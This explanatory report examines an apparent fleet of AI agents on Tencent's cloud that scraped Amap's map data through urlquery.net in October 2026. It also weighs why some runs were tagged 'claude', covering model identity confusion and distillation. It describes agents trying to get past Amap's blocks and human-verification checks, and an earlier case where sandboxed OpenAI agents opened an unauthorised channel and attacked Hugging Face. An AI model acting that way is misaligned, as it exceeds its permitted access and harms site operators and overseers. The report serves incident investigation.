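# The "claude" labels on AI agent runs that collected Amap data from Tencent's cloud, October 2026

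## The agents, the map service and the researchers who found them

In late September and early October 2026, AI agents running on Tencent's cloud tried to collect data from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Both companies are Chinese, but some of the agents labelled their work "claude", the name of a model from the American company Anthropic. It was not obvious why they used that label or whether it was accurate.

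An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish.

The map service is Amap, known in Chinese as Gaode and roughly China's counterpart to Google Maps. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, cite Alibaba's figure of nearly one billion monthly active users. Amap shows what share of its users navigate to each entrance of a large place, and most of the agents were looking for this information. At Chengdu Zoo, for example, 71% of users head for the north gate, 23% for the east gate and 6% for the southeast gate. Other runs had the same question about parks, museums and hospitals. An ordinary visitor can read these numbers off the page, as 钛媒体's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, an article from the Chinese technology press, points out. The same article notes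 that the researchers never saw the wording of the tasks and inferred it from the programs that the agents wrote. The questions look like test items because each has a short answer that a grader can check and that a model is unlikely to know without looking it up.

Amap does not welcome automated visitors, though, and when it blocked the agents many of them tried to get past its restrictions.

### Why outsiders could read the record

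The agents left traces on urlquery.net, a public service for checking suspicious web addresses. When someone submits a link, urlquery opens the page in its own browser, runs the page's code, and publishes a scan report with the page's title, a screenshot and a list of the browser's network requests.

Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026) quotes the news site TechCrunch as saying that agents often use urlquery to load websites they cannot open themselves, which leaves a record that researchers can study. The agents also make little effort to hide. Many runs attached a short text tag to their submissions, and some of these tags contained the word "claude".

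The record has holes. Some of the logs expire, as FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) notes, so any count of the agents' activity is a minimum.

### Why people were already looking

Researchers had started to search such records because of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation opened an unauthorised channel through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Other researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using public wikis as noticeboards.

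On 23 September the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of urlquery's scan reports. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, the earliest from November 2025. They linked at least some of these scans to the agents that others had traced to OpenAI. A week later they published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which also drew partly on urlquery.

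Between those two publications, Rowan Howard-Jones, who would soon help lead the Amap investigation, published a smaller one. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (H-J, 2026) examined some 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade statistics site and concluded that OpenAI agents were very probably responsible. Part of the evidence was that the agents had given their pages names containing "CHATGPT" and "OAI". Forty minutes after one burst of scans, a page listing exactly the same addresses also appeared on a wiki that OpenAI's agents were known to use. Of the 54 internet addresses behind that page and related activity, 45 had also been used to make edits in the earlier wiki incident. The labels and the network evidence therefore pointed to the same company, whereas in the Amap case they pointed to different ones.

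The Amap discovery came out of a hackathon on "AI swarm dynamics" hosted by AI Digest and Grove Research. Researchers from several institutions joined it on 3 October to build tools for analysing the Hugging Face incident. One participant already had software for sorting urlquery traffic. According to FintecDaily, a simple frequency count then showed that Amap was the most scanned site on urlquery on 4 October, which nobody had expected.

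The team, which called itself the Swarmchasers, is an independent group with members from several countries, some of whom publish under pseudonyms. It released a preliminary report, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), on 4 October, while the agents were still running. The full report, by Eicher and colleagues, followed on 14 October. The two reports have nearly the same title and many of the same contributors, but some claims are worded more confidently in one than in the other.

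### How much the agents did

The first batch of twenty scans, all about the Summer Palace in Beijing, arrived at 20:57 UTC on 28 September. Perez and colleagues point out that this was three days after OpenAI disclosed a pause in tool use by its most capable models. The timing makes OpenAI a less likely source than it would have been a month earlier, but does not rule it out.

Activity stayed low for several days, with 144 scan reports on nine places on 30 September, none on 2 October and four on 3 October. It then jumped to 1,810 reports on 213 places on 4 October. Four to eight runs were usually active at once that day, with a peak of fourteen, and they covered 51 places in the busiest hour. The scans stopped early on 5 October and resumed about eight hours later, mostly on places where the agents had not finished. The last traces date from 8 October.

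Published totals for the attempts to extract data from Amap differ. Eicher and colleagues write of more than 2,600, while *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives 2,818. Neither explains the gap, which may come from different cut-off dates. 钛媒体 counted 2,599 submissions up to the evening of 5 October, and the agents carried on for about three days after that. If the "more than 2,600" rests on that earlier count, the higher number may cover the whole period, though no source confirms this.

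A much larger number also in circulation, at least 35,300, is the total of requests that reached Amap through the submissions up to 5 October. When urlquery opens one page, its browser may send dozens of requests. Only 1,676 of the requests directly got a response code that means success, and even that overstates how well the agents did, because many of those responses were just pages asking the visitor to prove that they were human.

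Most attempts failed. In a sample of 2,372 scan reports up to the afternoon of 4 October, 45% ended at an Amap page with no data or at a demand to log in, 24% at a blank page and 5% at a human-verification test. Another 13% showed a page that the agent had written. Perez and colleagues list five places for which a run had returned the entrance shares by 6 October, but they could connect one of them, the Shanghai Museum, to the group only by inference. A number in a scan report does not prove that the task was finished, because the researchers could not tell whether an agent ever read the result, according to the Reuters story. They found no evidence that the agents had defeated Amap's main safeguards.

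### A fleet and not a swarm

The Swarmchasers called what they had found a "fleet", by which they mean many agents working in parallel on similar tasks with no sign of communication between them. They use "swarm" for agents that coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers looked for a shared channel, for agents reading one another's results and for changes of method that happened everywhere at once, and found none of these.

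In a swarm, one agent could start using a label and the others could pick it up. In a fleet, a label that recurs across many runs more likely comes from something the runs share, such as the model or the instructions. However, Perez and colleagues found that some programs written for one place reappeared in work on another, each time after the original was public on urlquery, so agents that never exchanged a message could still have copied from the public record.

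### The trail to Tencent

Many runs sent their results to temporary inboxes on webhook.site, a service that gives out disposable web addresses and logs whatever arrives there. The service also records the internet address used to create each inbox. In the preliminary report, 14 of the 15 Amap inboxes that the researchers could read were created from servers in Hong Kong belonging to Tencent Cloud, Tencent's computing rental business. FintecDaily and 钛媒体 both give a later count of 17 out of 17. None of these sources explains what happened to the one exception in the earlier count, but the pattern is strong in both.

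A second clue came from the agents' own programs, which ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that reaches the internet only through an intermediary server, or proxy. Proxies commonly add a line to each request they forward, and this one's line ended in "hysandbox-ats". The "ats" stands for Apache Traffic Server, a common piece of proxy software. The "hysandbox" matches a security certificate that Tencent obtained on 18 August for addresses under that name on one of its cloud domains.

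Anyone who runs a proxy can give it any name, so the name would be weak evidence by itself. The name, the Hong Kong addresses and the certificate together are good evidence that the sandbox was Tencent's.

The evidence linking the fleet to Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of AI models and the unit that builds it, is weaker. "Hy" is Hunyuan's brand prefix, and on this basis the preliminary report described the fleet as "likely from Tencent Hy". Downing (2026), in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, also told readers that the proxy's name pointed to the Hunyuan models. The full report more cautiously describes the sandbox as consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами*, writes that the name is what connects the proxy to Hunyuan. A team elsewhere in Tencent could have used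 a sandbox that the Hunyuan unit had built, or one that merely inherited the prefix.

Two other pieces of evidence are consistent with this but weaker. Tags from late in the UTC day carried the next day's date, which is consistent with Chinese time, eight hours ahead of UTC, but also with the time in much of East Asia. On 7 October an agent told the researchers that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox", but it had reached them through an invitation hidden in the web page of the preliminary report, and that page already named both Tencent and the proxy. The agent may have been describing its surroundings or repeating what it had read.

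### What a host does not reveal

Conclusively tracing the agents to Tencent's servers would still not identify the model. The host, the operator, the harness and the model are easily confused, and they can come from one company or from four different ones. The host owns the machines. The operator gives the agents their tasks and is responsible for them. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it instructions and tools and may also give it a name. The model produces the text and the code.

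Tencent Cloud rents servers to outside customers, so its addresses alone identify only the host. FintecDaily makes this point and cautions that the evidence could not establish that Tencent operated the agents. The sandbox narrows the field, since an ordinary customer would not normally sit behind a proxy that shares its name with a Tencent certificate. Tencent settled the matter of the operator when it acknowledged the agents on 16 October, saying that it had used them to evaluate third-party models. (Alibaba declined to comment.)

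None of this shows which model wrote the agents' programs. The programs run in a sandbox, but the model that writes them can run on another company's machines and send its instructions over the internet. A developer can also download the weights of an openly released model and run it on its own hardware. In either case, the programs' requests would go through the same proxy, with the same line attached to each. Companies also have ordinary reasons to run their competitors' models, most obviously to compare them with their own.

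Other investigators have had the same difficulty. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a case from 14 October in which agents seem to have searched newspaper archives through urlquery, and the entry reads "Model and operator unknown." Another entry from the same day names the models, including versions of GLM from the Chinese company Zhipu, but that activity came from runs of public benchmarks.

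Outsiders could not see the Amap fleet's harness or the traffic between the agents and their model. They could read only the programs and tags that the runs had written themselves, including the "claude" labels on 211 of the scan reports in the first count.

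## Before October: other companies' models that called themselves Claude

By October 2026, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had called themselves Claude, and models from OpenAI and xAI had occasionally named Claude or Anthropic too. This can happen in several ways, only one of which involves Claude actually running.

### Where a model gets its name

A language model generates the name it gives for itself as it does any other word, by picking a likely continuation of the text so far, rather than by looking up a stored identifier. Which name is likely depends on the text the model first learned from, the training its developer added later, and its current instructions.

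The text a model trains on first is enormous, and much of it comes from the web. According to a theory Anthropic published in February 2026, summarised in *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?*, a model learns at this stage to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and forum posters. Later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The web now contains many conversations in which the assistant is Claude, so a model may pick up "Claude" as a normal name for an assistant even if its developer never deliberately collected Claude's answers. Something similar happened earlier with ChatGPT. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a LessWrong forum post surveying 190 models, recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release virtually any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it.

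Developers can correct a wrong name in later training with examples in which the model gives its proper name, but later training can also introduce a wrong name. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and if some of those outputs contain the sentence "I'm Claude", the new model learns to say it too. Developers can filter such sentences out, so a model distilled from Claude doesn't necessarily call itself Claude.

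Instructions can override both kinds of training. Most chat services put a system prompt, text the user does not see, before each conversation, and it often includes the model's name. The service OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. According to 16x Eval, a company that sells software for comparing models, users complained that the models were confused about who they were when requests had no system prompt, and OpenRouter began adding a default message with the right name to every request.

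A harness can supply the wrong name in the same way. The instructions in a harness written for Claude may tell the model that it is Claude, and another company's model run in that harness will probably call itself Claude too. Such combinations are common enough to matter. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report for September, mentions customers who used DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness.

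Models are also bad at noticing that such information is false. *The Mirror Test* (2026) describes an informal test by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. One model was given a fabricated record that named a different model, and it accepted the record as proof of its own identity.

There is little sign that models can work out their identity by examining themselves. Research from 2024 came to contradictory conclusions about whether models can tell their own writing from that of other models. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models and found them largely incapable of it. Researchers still dispute whether models can observe their own internal workings at all. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year's worth of experiments on the question with many models and called the results "fairly messy", since other factors could explain much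 of what had looked like introspection.

### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

Two prominent Chinese models called themselves Claude in the summer of 2026. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 did so in June while running under a minimal system prompt, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in July.

The prompt in the GLM case contained almost no instructions, so the name is unlikely to have come from a harness written for Claude. More likely, GLM picked it up in training or the request was secretly passed to Claude itself. An incident like this does not show which of the two happened, or how often the model would call itself Claude again.

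Kimi K3's case coincided with a political dispute. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 using outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

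Xian's joke makes it hard to believe that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable, but it does not settle the matter. Fable 5 seems to have existed outside Anthropic before July, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on it to 12 June. A developer can also add another model's outputs late in training. And the joke does not rule out copying from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

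In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, but the Moonshot campaigns it describes targeted the Opus models, which rank below Fable. The only attempt to distill Fable that the report describes in any detail was by Zhipu. So K3 may well have learned from Claude, but the evidence for Kratsios's claim about Fable is weaker.

### Asking many models at once

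Individual screenshots tend to circulate because they are funny or embarrassing, so they are a poor guide to how common the mistake is. By 2024 researchers were calling it "identity confusion", and a test of 27 models that year found it in about a quarter of them. The researchers who ran the test also compared the models' outputs. They concluded that the models were making the names up, and did not find that one developer had copied another's model.

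*Who do LLMs self identify as* is a much larger test. It began with 238 models on OpenRouter and dropped those for which every provider seemed to insert hidden instructions. If the one-word message "hi" arrived as more than about ten tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), someone had probably added text. That left 180 models, and the researchers added ten more with public weights, which they ran themselves. Each model got eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt, for a total of 320 answers per model.

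About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, or at most three times out of 320. Across all models the rate was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. Three versions of Moonshot's Kimi (K2, K2-0905 and K2.5) were unusually consistent. When they gave a wrong name, it was Claude in roughly 95 to 100% of cases. That figure covers only their wrong names, so it doesn't show how often Kimi calls itself Claude overall. Other models were less consistent. Perceptron Mk1, for example, gave a wrong name 88% of the time but spread its answers over more than a dozen identities.

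The models made the fewest errors when questioned in English and the most in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also questioned in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and DeepSeek in reply to another.

The survey also included leading questions ("Are you X?"), with three invented names among them to measure how often models say yes regardless of the name. Models answered yes most often for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none answered yes for Llama or Mistral. An investigator who asks unknown models "Are you Claude?" will therefore get some false yeses.

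A smaller test from September, The Stochastic Parrot's *The Self-Assessment* (2026), asked 23 models which company had made them. Five named the wrong one on the first try. DeepSeek V4 Pro named Claude all three times the site asked. xAI's Grok 4.7 named its own maker twice and Claude once, while MiniMax M3 gave three different names, none of them its own. With so few models and questions, the overall rate means little, but the DeepSeek result suggests more than a one-off error. The older DeepSeek V3 had tended to say it was ChatGPT.

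The newest models from the leading American companies are better at naming their own family. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to guess which model they were, again with no system prompt, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. The models identified their family correctly but did not know their version or their tier, such as whether they were the small Haiku or the larger Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 even guessed about the same score for themselves on a general index of AI capability.

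Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities. Their answers about which model they were hardly changed. When they did, it was mostly because a model had found its training cutoff and assumed it must have been released after that date. Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, and suggests that a model's description of itself draws more on what others have written about earlier models than on its own behaviour.

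These tests suggest that "I'm Claude" is decent evidence of a model's identity if the only candidates are models that rarely get their names wrong, but much weaker evidence if the candidates include Kimi or DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of these results come from direct questions with no system prompt, and a model working inside a harness may behave differently. The Swarmchasers later ran their own test to see which models call themselves Claude.

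### Anthropic's disclosures about distillation

When a Chinese model calls itself Claude, many people immediately suspect distillation, largely because Anthropic published evidence of it throughout 2026. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there typically get it through resellers who run many fake accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, was the first disclosure. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges (a request and Claude's response) by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. According to eWeek, the letter described almost 25,000 accounts, active between 22 April and 5 June, that were used to extract some 28 million responses.

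The September report went further and named seven companies:

| Company | What Anthropic says it did | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained its Qwen models on the result | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training | over 23 million | May to July |
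| DeepSeek | Did the same with selected customers | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Captured Claude's reasoning and cleaned it up to train its GLM models | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude | no figure | no period |
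| MiniMax | Ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations | no figure | no period |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's figure, for example, is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks, while Moonshot's covers three months.

Several of these campaigns aimed mainly to collect Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Alibaba got Claude to put this reasoning into the visible text by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Anthropic sends out a reference code in place of the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the original text. This lets a laboratory collect long records of how Claude works through a task, as well as its answers.

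GLM 5.2 was already calling itself Claude in June, and Anthropic observed Zhipu's campaign in June and July. The campaign therefore probably came too late to explain why the model used the name, although Zhipu may have had Claude's outputs from an earlier source.

Tencent does not appear in the February disclosure, in the June accusation against Alibaba or among the seven companies in September. It is also not on the US government's list, which comes from a joint report by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The report, summarised in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024.

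This is some evidence that Tencent did not train on Claude's outputs, since both Anthropic and the agencies were looking hard for Chinese distillers, but it does not rule it out. Anthropic listed only the companies it could identify with high confidence, and the SenseTime case shows that a laboratory can buy transcripts from a middleman. The requests behind those transcripts came from other people's accounts, so Anthropic would struggle to trace them to the buyer.

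### Users who asked for Kimi and got Claude

In the Moonshot and DeepSeek cases, Claude really was running. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

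DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for text that showed which harness the customer was using, such as Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode, and sent some of those customers' requests on to Claude Opus. Someone who used DeepSeek inside Claude Code could therefore see the name "Claude" either because the harness supplied it or because Claude wrote the answer. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and replayed the sessions through Claude afterwards.

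林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, distinguishes relaying from distillation. A distilled model has learned from another model's outputs but produces its own answers. With relaying, the outside model produces the answer each time a customer asks. A company can do both, as Moonshot did when it relayed requests and then trained on some of the results.

This is a problem for every test that reaches a model over the internet. The Self-Assessment states that each answer came from the model it had requested, but a routing service can at most confirm which company received a question, not what the company did with it. Relaying is not the most likely explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers, because DeepSeek reportedly picked out users of coding harnesses, and a short question about the model's maker does not look like it came from one. Only a test on the researcher's own hardware rules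 out relaying completely, and ten of the 190 models in the survey were tested that way.

### How the accused companies replied

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours, according to 林. In the days before Anthropic's report came out, China's commerce ministry had called the US agencies' accusations groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. The government had responded similarly in July. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports its position that the country's AI sector had progressed independently.

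None of these replies addresses the specific numbers, accounts or dates. But the numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Some of the pushback came from American companies. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, the letter defended distillation as an essential and very common technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without permission. Anthropic does not really dispute the letter's defence of the technique. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models and objects to doing it covertly and without authorisation.

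### Why a wrong name does not prove distillation

The best argument that a wrong name indicates distillation is that the model gives the same one consistently. A model that nearly always says Claude when it gets its own name wrong was probably trained on a lot of text in which the speaker is Claude. *Who do LLMs self identify as* cites Kimi's consistency as support for the view that Moonshot trained on Claude. Anthropic's evidence about Moonshot's accounts also supports this view.

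Even for Kimi, the name does not fully match the accusations. The US agencies claim in their report that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If the name simply showed which model the training data came from, K2 should mistakenly call itself ChatGPT, but it calls itself Claude instead. The agencies' list of sources may be incomplete, or K2 may have picked up the name somewhere else, and the name alone is not enough to tell which.

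Claude's own errors about its identity are an even bigger problem for the argument. When Claude tells a Chinese user that it is Qwen or DeepSeek, few people would conclude that Anthropic distilled a Chinese model. A simpler explanation is that AI assistants mentioned in Chinese text are often DeepSeek or Qwen, so Claude becomes likely to produce those names when the conversation is in Chinese. Anyone who accepts this explanation for Claude can't consistently rule out a similar one for other companies' models.

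A wrong name can even appear without any new outside text. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) started with a small Qwen model that always named itself correctly. He trained it on its own answers, and the model chose its own reward for each one, from 0 to 9. Over 60 training runs, the model drifted in many directions, and some versions took on other identities, from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model this small may drift more easily than a large one. Still, no other model's outputs went into the training, so the names must have come from what the model already contained.

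Distillation can also be indirect. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model allows anyone to train other models on R1's outputs, as 林 notes. If a developer trained a model on the outputs of another model that had learned from Claude, the new model could also call itself Claude, even if the developer had never had any contact with Anthropic.

Anthropic used internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, rather than names, to work out who was behind the campaigns it disclosed in February. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. The company whose model receives the requests holds that kind of evidence, so outsiders who find a "claude" label on someone else's agents, as the Swarmchasers did in October, have to look for other clues.

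## 30 September to 7 October: the labels appear and the first report rejects them

The first "claude" label reached urlquery at 23:36 UTC on 30 September, two days after the fleet's first scans of Amap. It was the word "claude" inside one of a run's tags, and neither urlquery nor Anthropic had put it there. The run hadn't been asked which model it was, unlike the models that gave wrong names in the surveys.

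### What the agents wrote

Agents in the earlier United Nations case left similar tags. H-J prints several of them, including "CHATGPTTEST1" and "CHATGPT_1610_2000_125192", a name followed by numbers. A third, "OAI_IFRAME_TRADABLE", seems to combine an abbreviation of OpenAI, the iframe technique for showing one web page inside another, and tradable industries, one of the agents' likely topics. The agents put these tags in the pages they wrote and in the addresses they submitted.

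An agent probably writes such tags to keep track of its own work. Urlquery's scan reports are public, so an agent that submits a page needs a way to find its own result among everyone else's. A tag can also help it tell its own attempts apart.

Eicher and colleagues report that the Amap agents packed whole programs into the web addresses they submitted, and that urlquery's browser ran each program when it opened the address. This left plenty of room for tags. Anything an agent writes into such an address becomes public with the scan report. Some of the Amap tags included a date. As an invented example, a run working on Chengdu Zoo on 5 October might have used "zoo-claude-1005".

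Even where the word "claude" plainly appears, it is unclear what it refers to. A run could have meant the model or a harness such as Claude Code. It could also have copied the word without meaning anything by it, because some programs in the fleet reappeared in work on other places, and any tag inside a copied program would have been copied too. Perez and colleagues treat the labels as runs "calling themselves Claude". The United Nations case supports this reading, because the names those agents put in their tags matched the network evidence about who had made them.

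Someone could also have planted the name deliberately. Rijo (2026) reported a case of this in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, a month before the fleet appeared. Scanners with no connection to Anthropic used the name of its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and those of 12 other AI crawlers while they looked for files in which developers keep passwords and keys. A crawler fills in its own name when it visits a site, so anybody can use any name, and some sites let in visitors with familiar names.

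A "claude" tag is just as easy to fake, but faking it offered no such advantage, since neither urlquery nor Amap had any reason to treat a tagged submission differently. Faking it would also have been a weak way to blame Anthropic, because most of the reports had no label and the proxy was still adding "hysandbox" to the requests it forwarded.

### How many labels there were

Perez and colleagues counted 211 scan reports with a "claude" label, 202 of them from 4 October. The fleet produced 1,810 reports that day, so about 11% had the label. From 30 September to 3 October, at most nine of 215 reports had it, or about 4%.

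The agents' first 58 submissions, up to 18:00 UTC on 30 September, all went directly to Amap's pages and had no "claude" label. The first label appeared in the next six hours, when the agents also made six submissions of a type that Perez and colleagues call "carrier", apparently pages containing a program the agent had written. An agent that writes its own page has more to name than one that submits an existing link, so the label may have appeared because the agents changed their method and not because a different model joined in. But six hours is a long window, so the timing could be a coincidence.

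The 11% is a share of reports, and one run can file many reports, so it doesn't show what share of the agents were Claude or thought they were. In another invented example, 20 runs file 100 reports. One run gets stuck on a difficult page and tries 11 times, filing a report each time with the "claude" tag it made up for its first attempt. The other 19 runs file the remaining 89 reports without the label. The share of labelled reports is 11%, although only one run in 20 used the name. The share would also be 11% if 11 of the 20 runs had each filed one labelled report.

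The real fleet averaged about 8.5 reports per place on 4 October. If each labelled run worked on one place and filed a typical number of reports, the 202 labelled reports came from about 24 runs. The true number could be much lower if the labelled runs filed unusually many reports, or much higher if each used the label only once or twice. Several runs could also have copied the label from one program that an earlier run had left on urlquery, which complicates the estimate further. The rise from 4% to 11% is also hard to interpret, because a few long runs could have caused it.

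The 1,608 reports without the label on 4 October are no more conclusive. An agent running on Claude has no particular need to label its reports, so a missing label is weak evidence against Claude. It also doesn't show that the reports with and without the label came from different models. In the surveys, most of the models that gave a wrong name did so only occasionally, and the same model could easily include a name in one tag and omit it from the next.

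The 11% also does not measure how often the model behind the labels would call itself Claude if asked. Estimating that would first require excluding the runs that never named a model. If only 30 runs had named a model in their tags and 24 of them had written "claude", the rate would be 80%, even with the same 202 labelled reports.

Hardly any of the labels can be a reaction to publicity, which gives them one advantage over later evidence. The main count stops at 00:45 UTC on 5 October, around the time the preliminary report came out. Less than three hours later, someone posted a note in one of the fleet's inboxes that cited the report and told the operator to change its infrastructure. From then on, agents could come across published claims about themselves, including the claim that some of them used the name Claude. A later inbox message suggested to the researchers that agents had found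 the report.

### The dates in the tags

Tags from late in the UTC day carry the next day's date, which fits Chinese time because the date in China changes at 16:00 UTC. The first "claude" label appeared at 23:36 UTC on 30 September, which was 07:36 on 1 October in Beijing.

How much a date reveals depends on the hour. At 23:36 UTC it is already the next day in Berlin, Nairobi and Beijing, so a tag from that time with the next day's date rules out the Americas but not much else. At 16:30 UTC it is the next day only in places at least as far ahead as China, such as Singapore, Japan and Australia, so a tag with the next day's date would also rule out Europe, Africa and India.

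Only a tag from between 15:00 and 16:00 UTC can distinguish China's time zone from Japan's, because Japan's date changes at 15:00 and China's at 16:00. A tag from 15:30 that still had the old date would point to China. Perez and colleagues describe the dates as China's. Eicher and colleagues write more cautiously in the full report that the dates suggest an East Asian time zone.

Neither wording helps identify the model, because a language model has no clock and gets the date from its instructions or from the machine where its code runs. Claude would have written the same date as GLM or Hy4 if it had run in the same sandbox.

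The dates partly repeat the evidence about the operator from the Hong Kong addresses, because Hong Kong and Beijing share a time zone. But cloud servers are often set to UTC wherever they are, so the local date suggests that somebody set the clock, or wrote the instructions, for people in the region.

An agent can look up the date with a single command but usually cannot look up its own name, so an accurate date does not make the name next to it more credible.

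### Why the first report rejected the label

Perez and colleagues concluded that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude" because the agents' code matched Tencent's Hy4 (one of the Hunyuan models) and Zhipu's GLM, but not Claude.

Comparisons like this rely on differences between programs that do the same job. Programmers differ in how they name variables ("result" or "r"), whether they write comments in Chinese, in English or not at all, and whether they check for errors after every step or only at the end. Language models also have such habits, which can persist from one task to the next.

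To identify an unknown model this way, an investigator gives several candidate models the same task, many times each. The candidates should work in similar harnesses, because instructions affect style. The investigator then looks for habits that are common in one model's programs and rare in the others', and checks which of these appear in the unknown programs. The investigator should also test the method on programs whose author is known, to see how often it picks the wrong model.

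The fleet's programs were difficult material for this. A program that has to fit into a web address is usually short, which leaves less room for comments, spacing and descriptive names. The task determines much of the rest, because any model's program has to load Amap's data, find the entrance shares and get them back to the agent. The agents also seem to have copied some programs, so ten similar ones might reflect one author's habits. The researchers had very little time as well, since they noticed the Amap traffic on 4 October and their first report is dated the same day.

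A comparison also can't identify a model it doesn't include. If another model wrote the code, the code will still look more like one of the candidates than the others. A result that favours GLM over Claude therefore doesn't rule out Kimi or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had both called themselves Claude in earlier tests, unless the researchers also compared code from those two models.

The result is puzzling mainly because it points to two models from different companies, Hy4 and GLM. The fleet may have contained both. If so, they could have written most of the programs while another model, conceivably even Claude, wrote the labelled ones. The code match is evidence against the label only if it holds for the programs from the labelled runs.

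The other possibility is that a single model wrote everything and the comparison could not tell Hy4 from GLM. This would matter less for the conclusion about Claude, since a method can fail to separate two similar models and still recognise a third that is very different. But the names Hy4 and GLM would then describe a style that several models may share, rather than identify two separate models.

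Hy4 fits the sandbox's name but would not by itself explain why a run would write "claude". GLM fits the label better, because GLM 5.2 had already called itself Claude in June, but it has no special connection to Tencent's sandbox. Tencent later denied that the activity came from its Hunyuan models, according to The Straits Times. If that is true, the match with Hy4 was false, and the match with GLM should be treated with more caution too, because it came from the same comparison.

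### When models learn to code from one another

Anthropic alleges that Zhipu trained GLM on Claude's reasoning. If it did, GLM may also have picked up some of Claude's coding habits, and someone comparing those habits could mistake either model for the other.

As an invented example, suppose a test attributes a program to GLM 90% of the time when GLM wrote it and 10% of the time when Claude did. A "GLM" result then favours GLM over Claude by nine to one. If GLM has learned so much from Claude that the test also attributes 45% of Claude's programs to GLM, the same result favours GLM by only two to one. Testing more programs helps only if they are not copies of one another.

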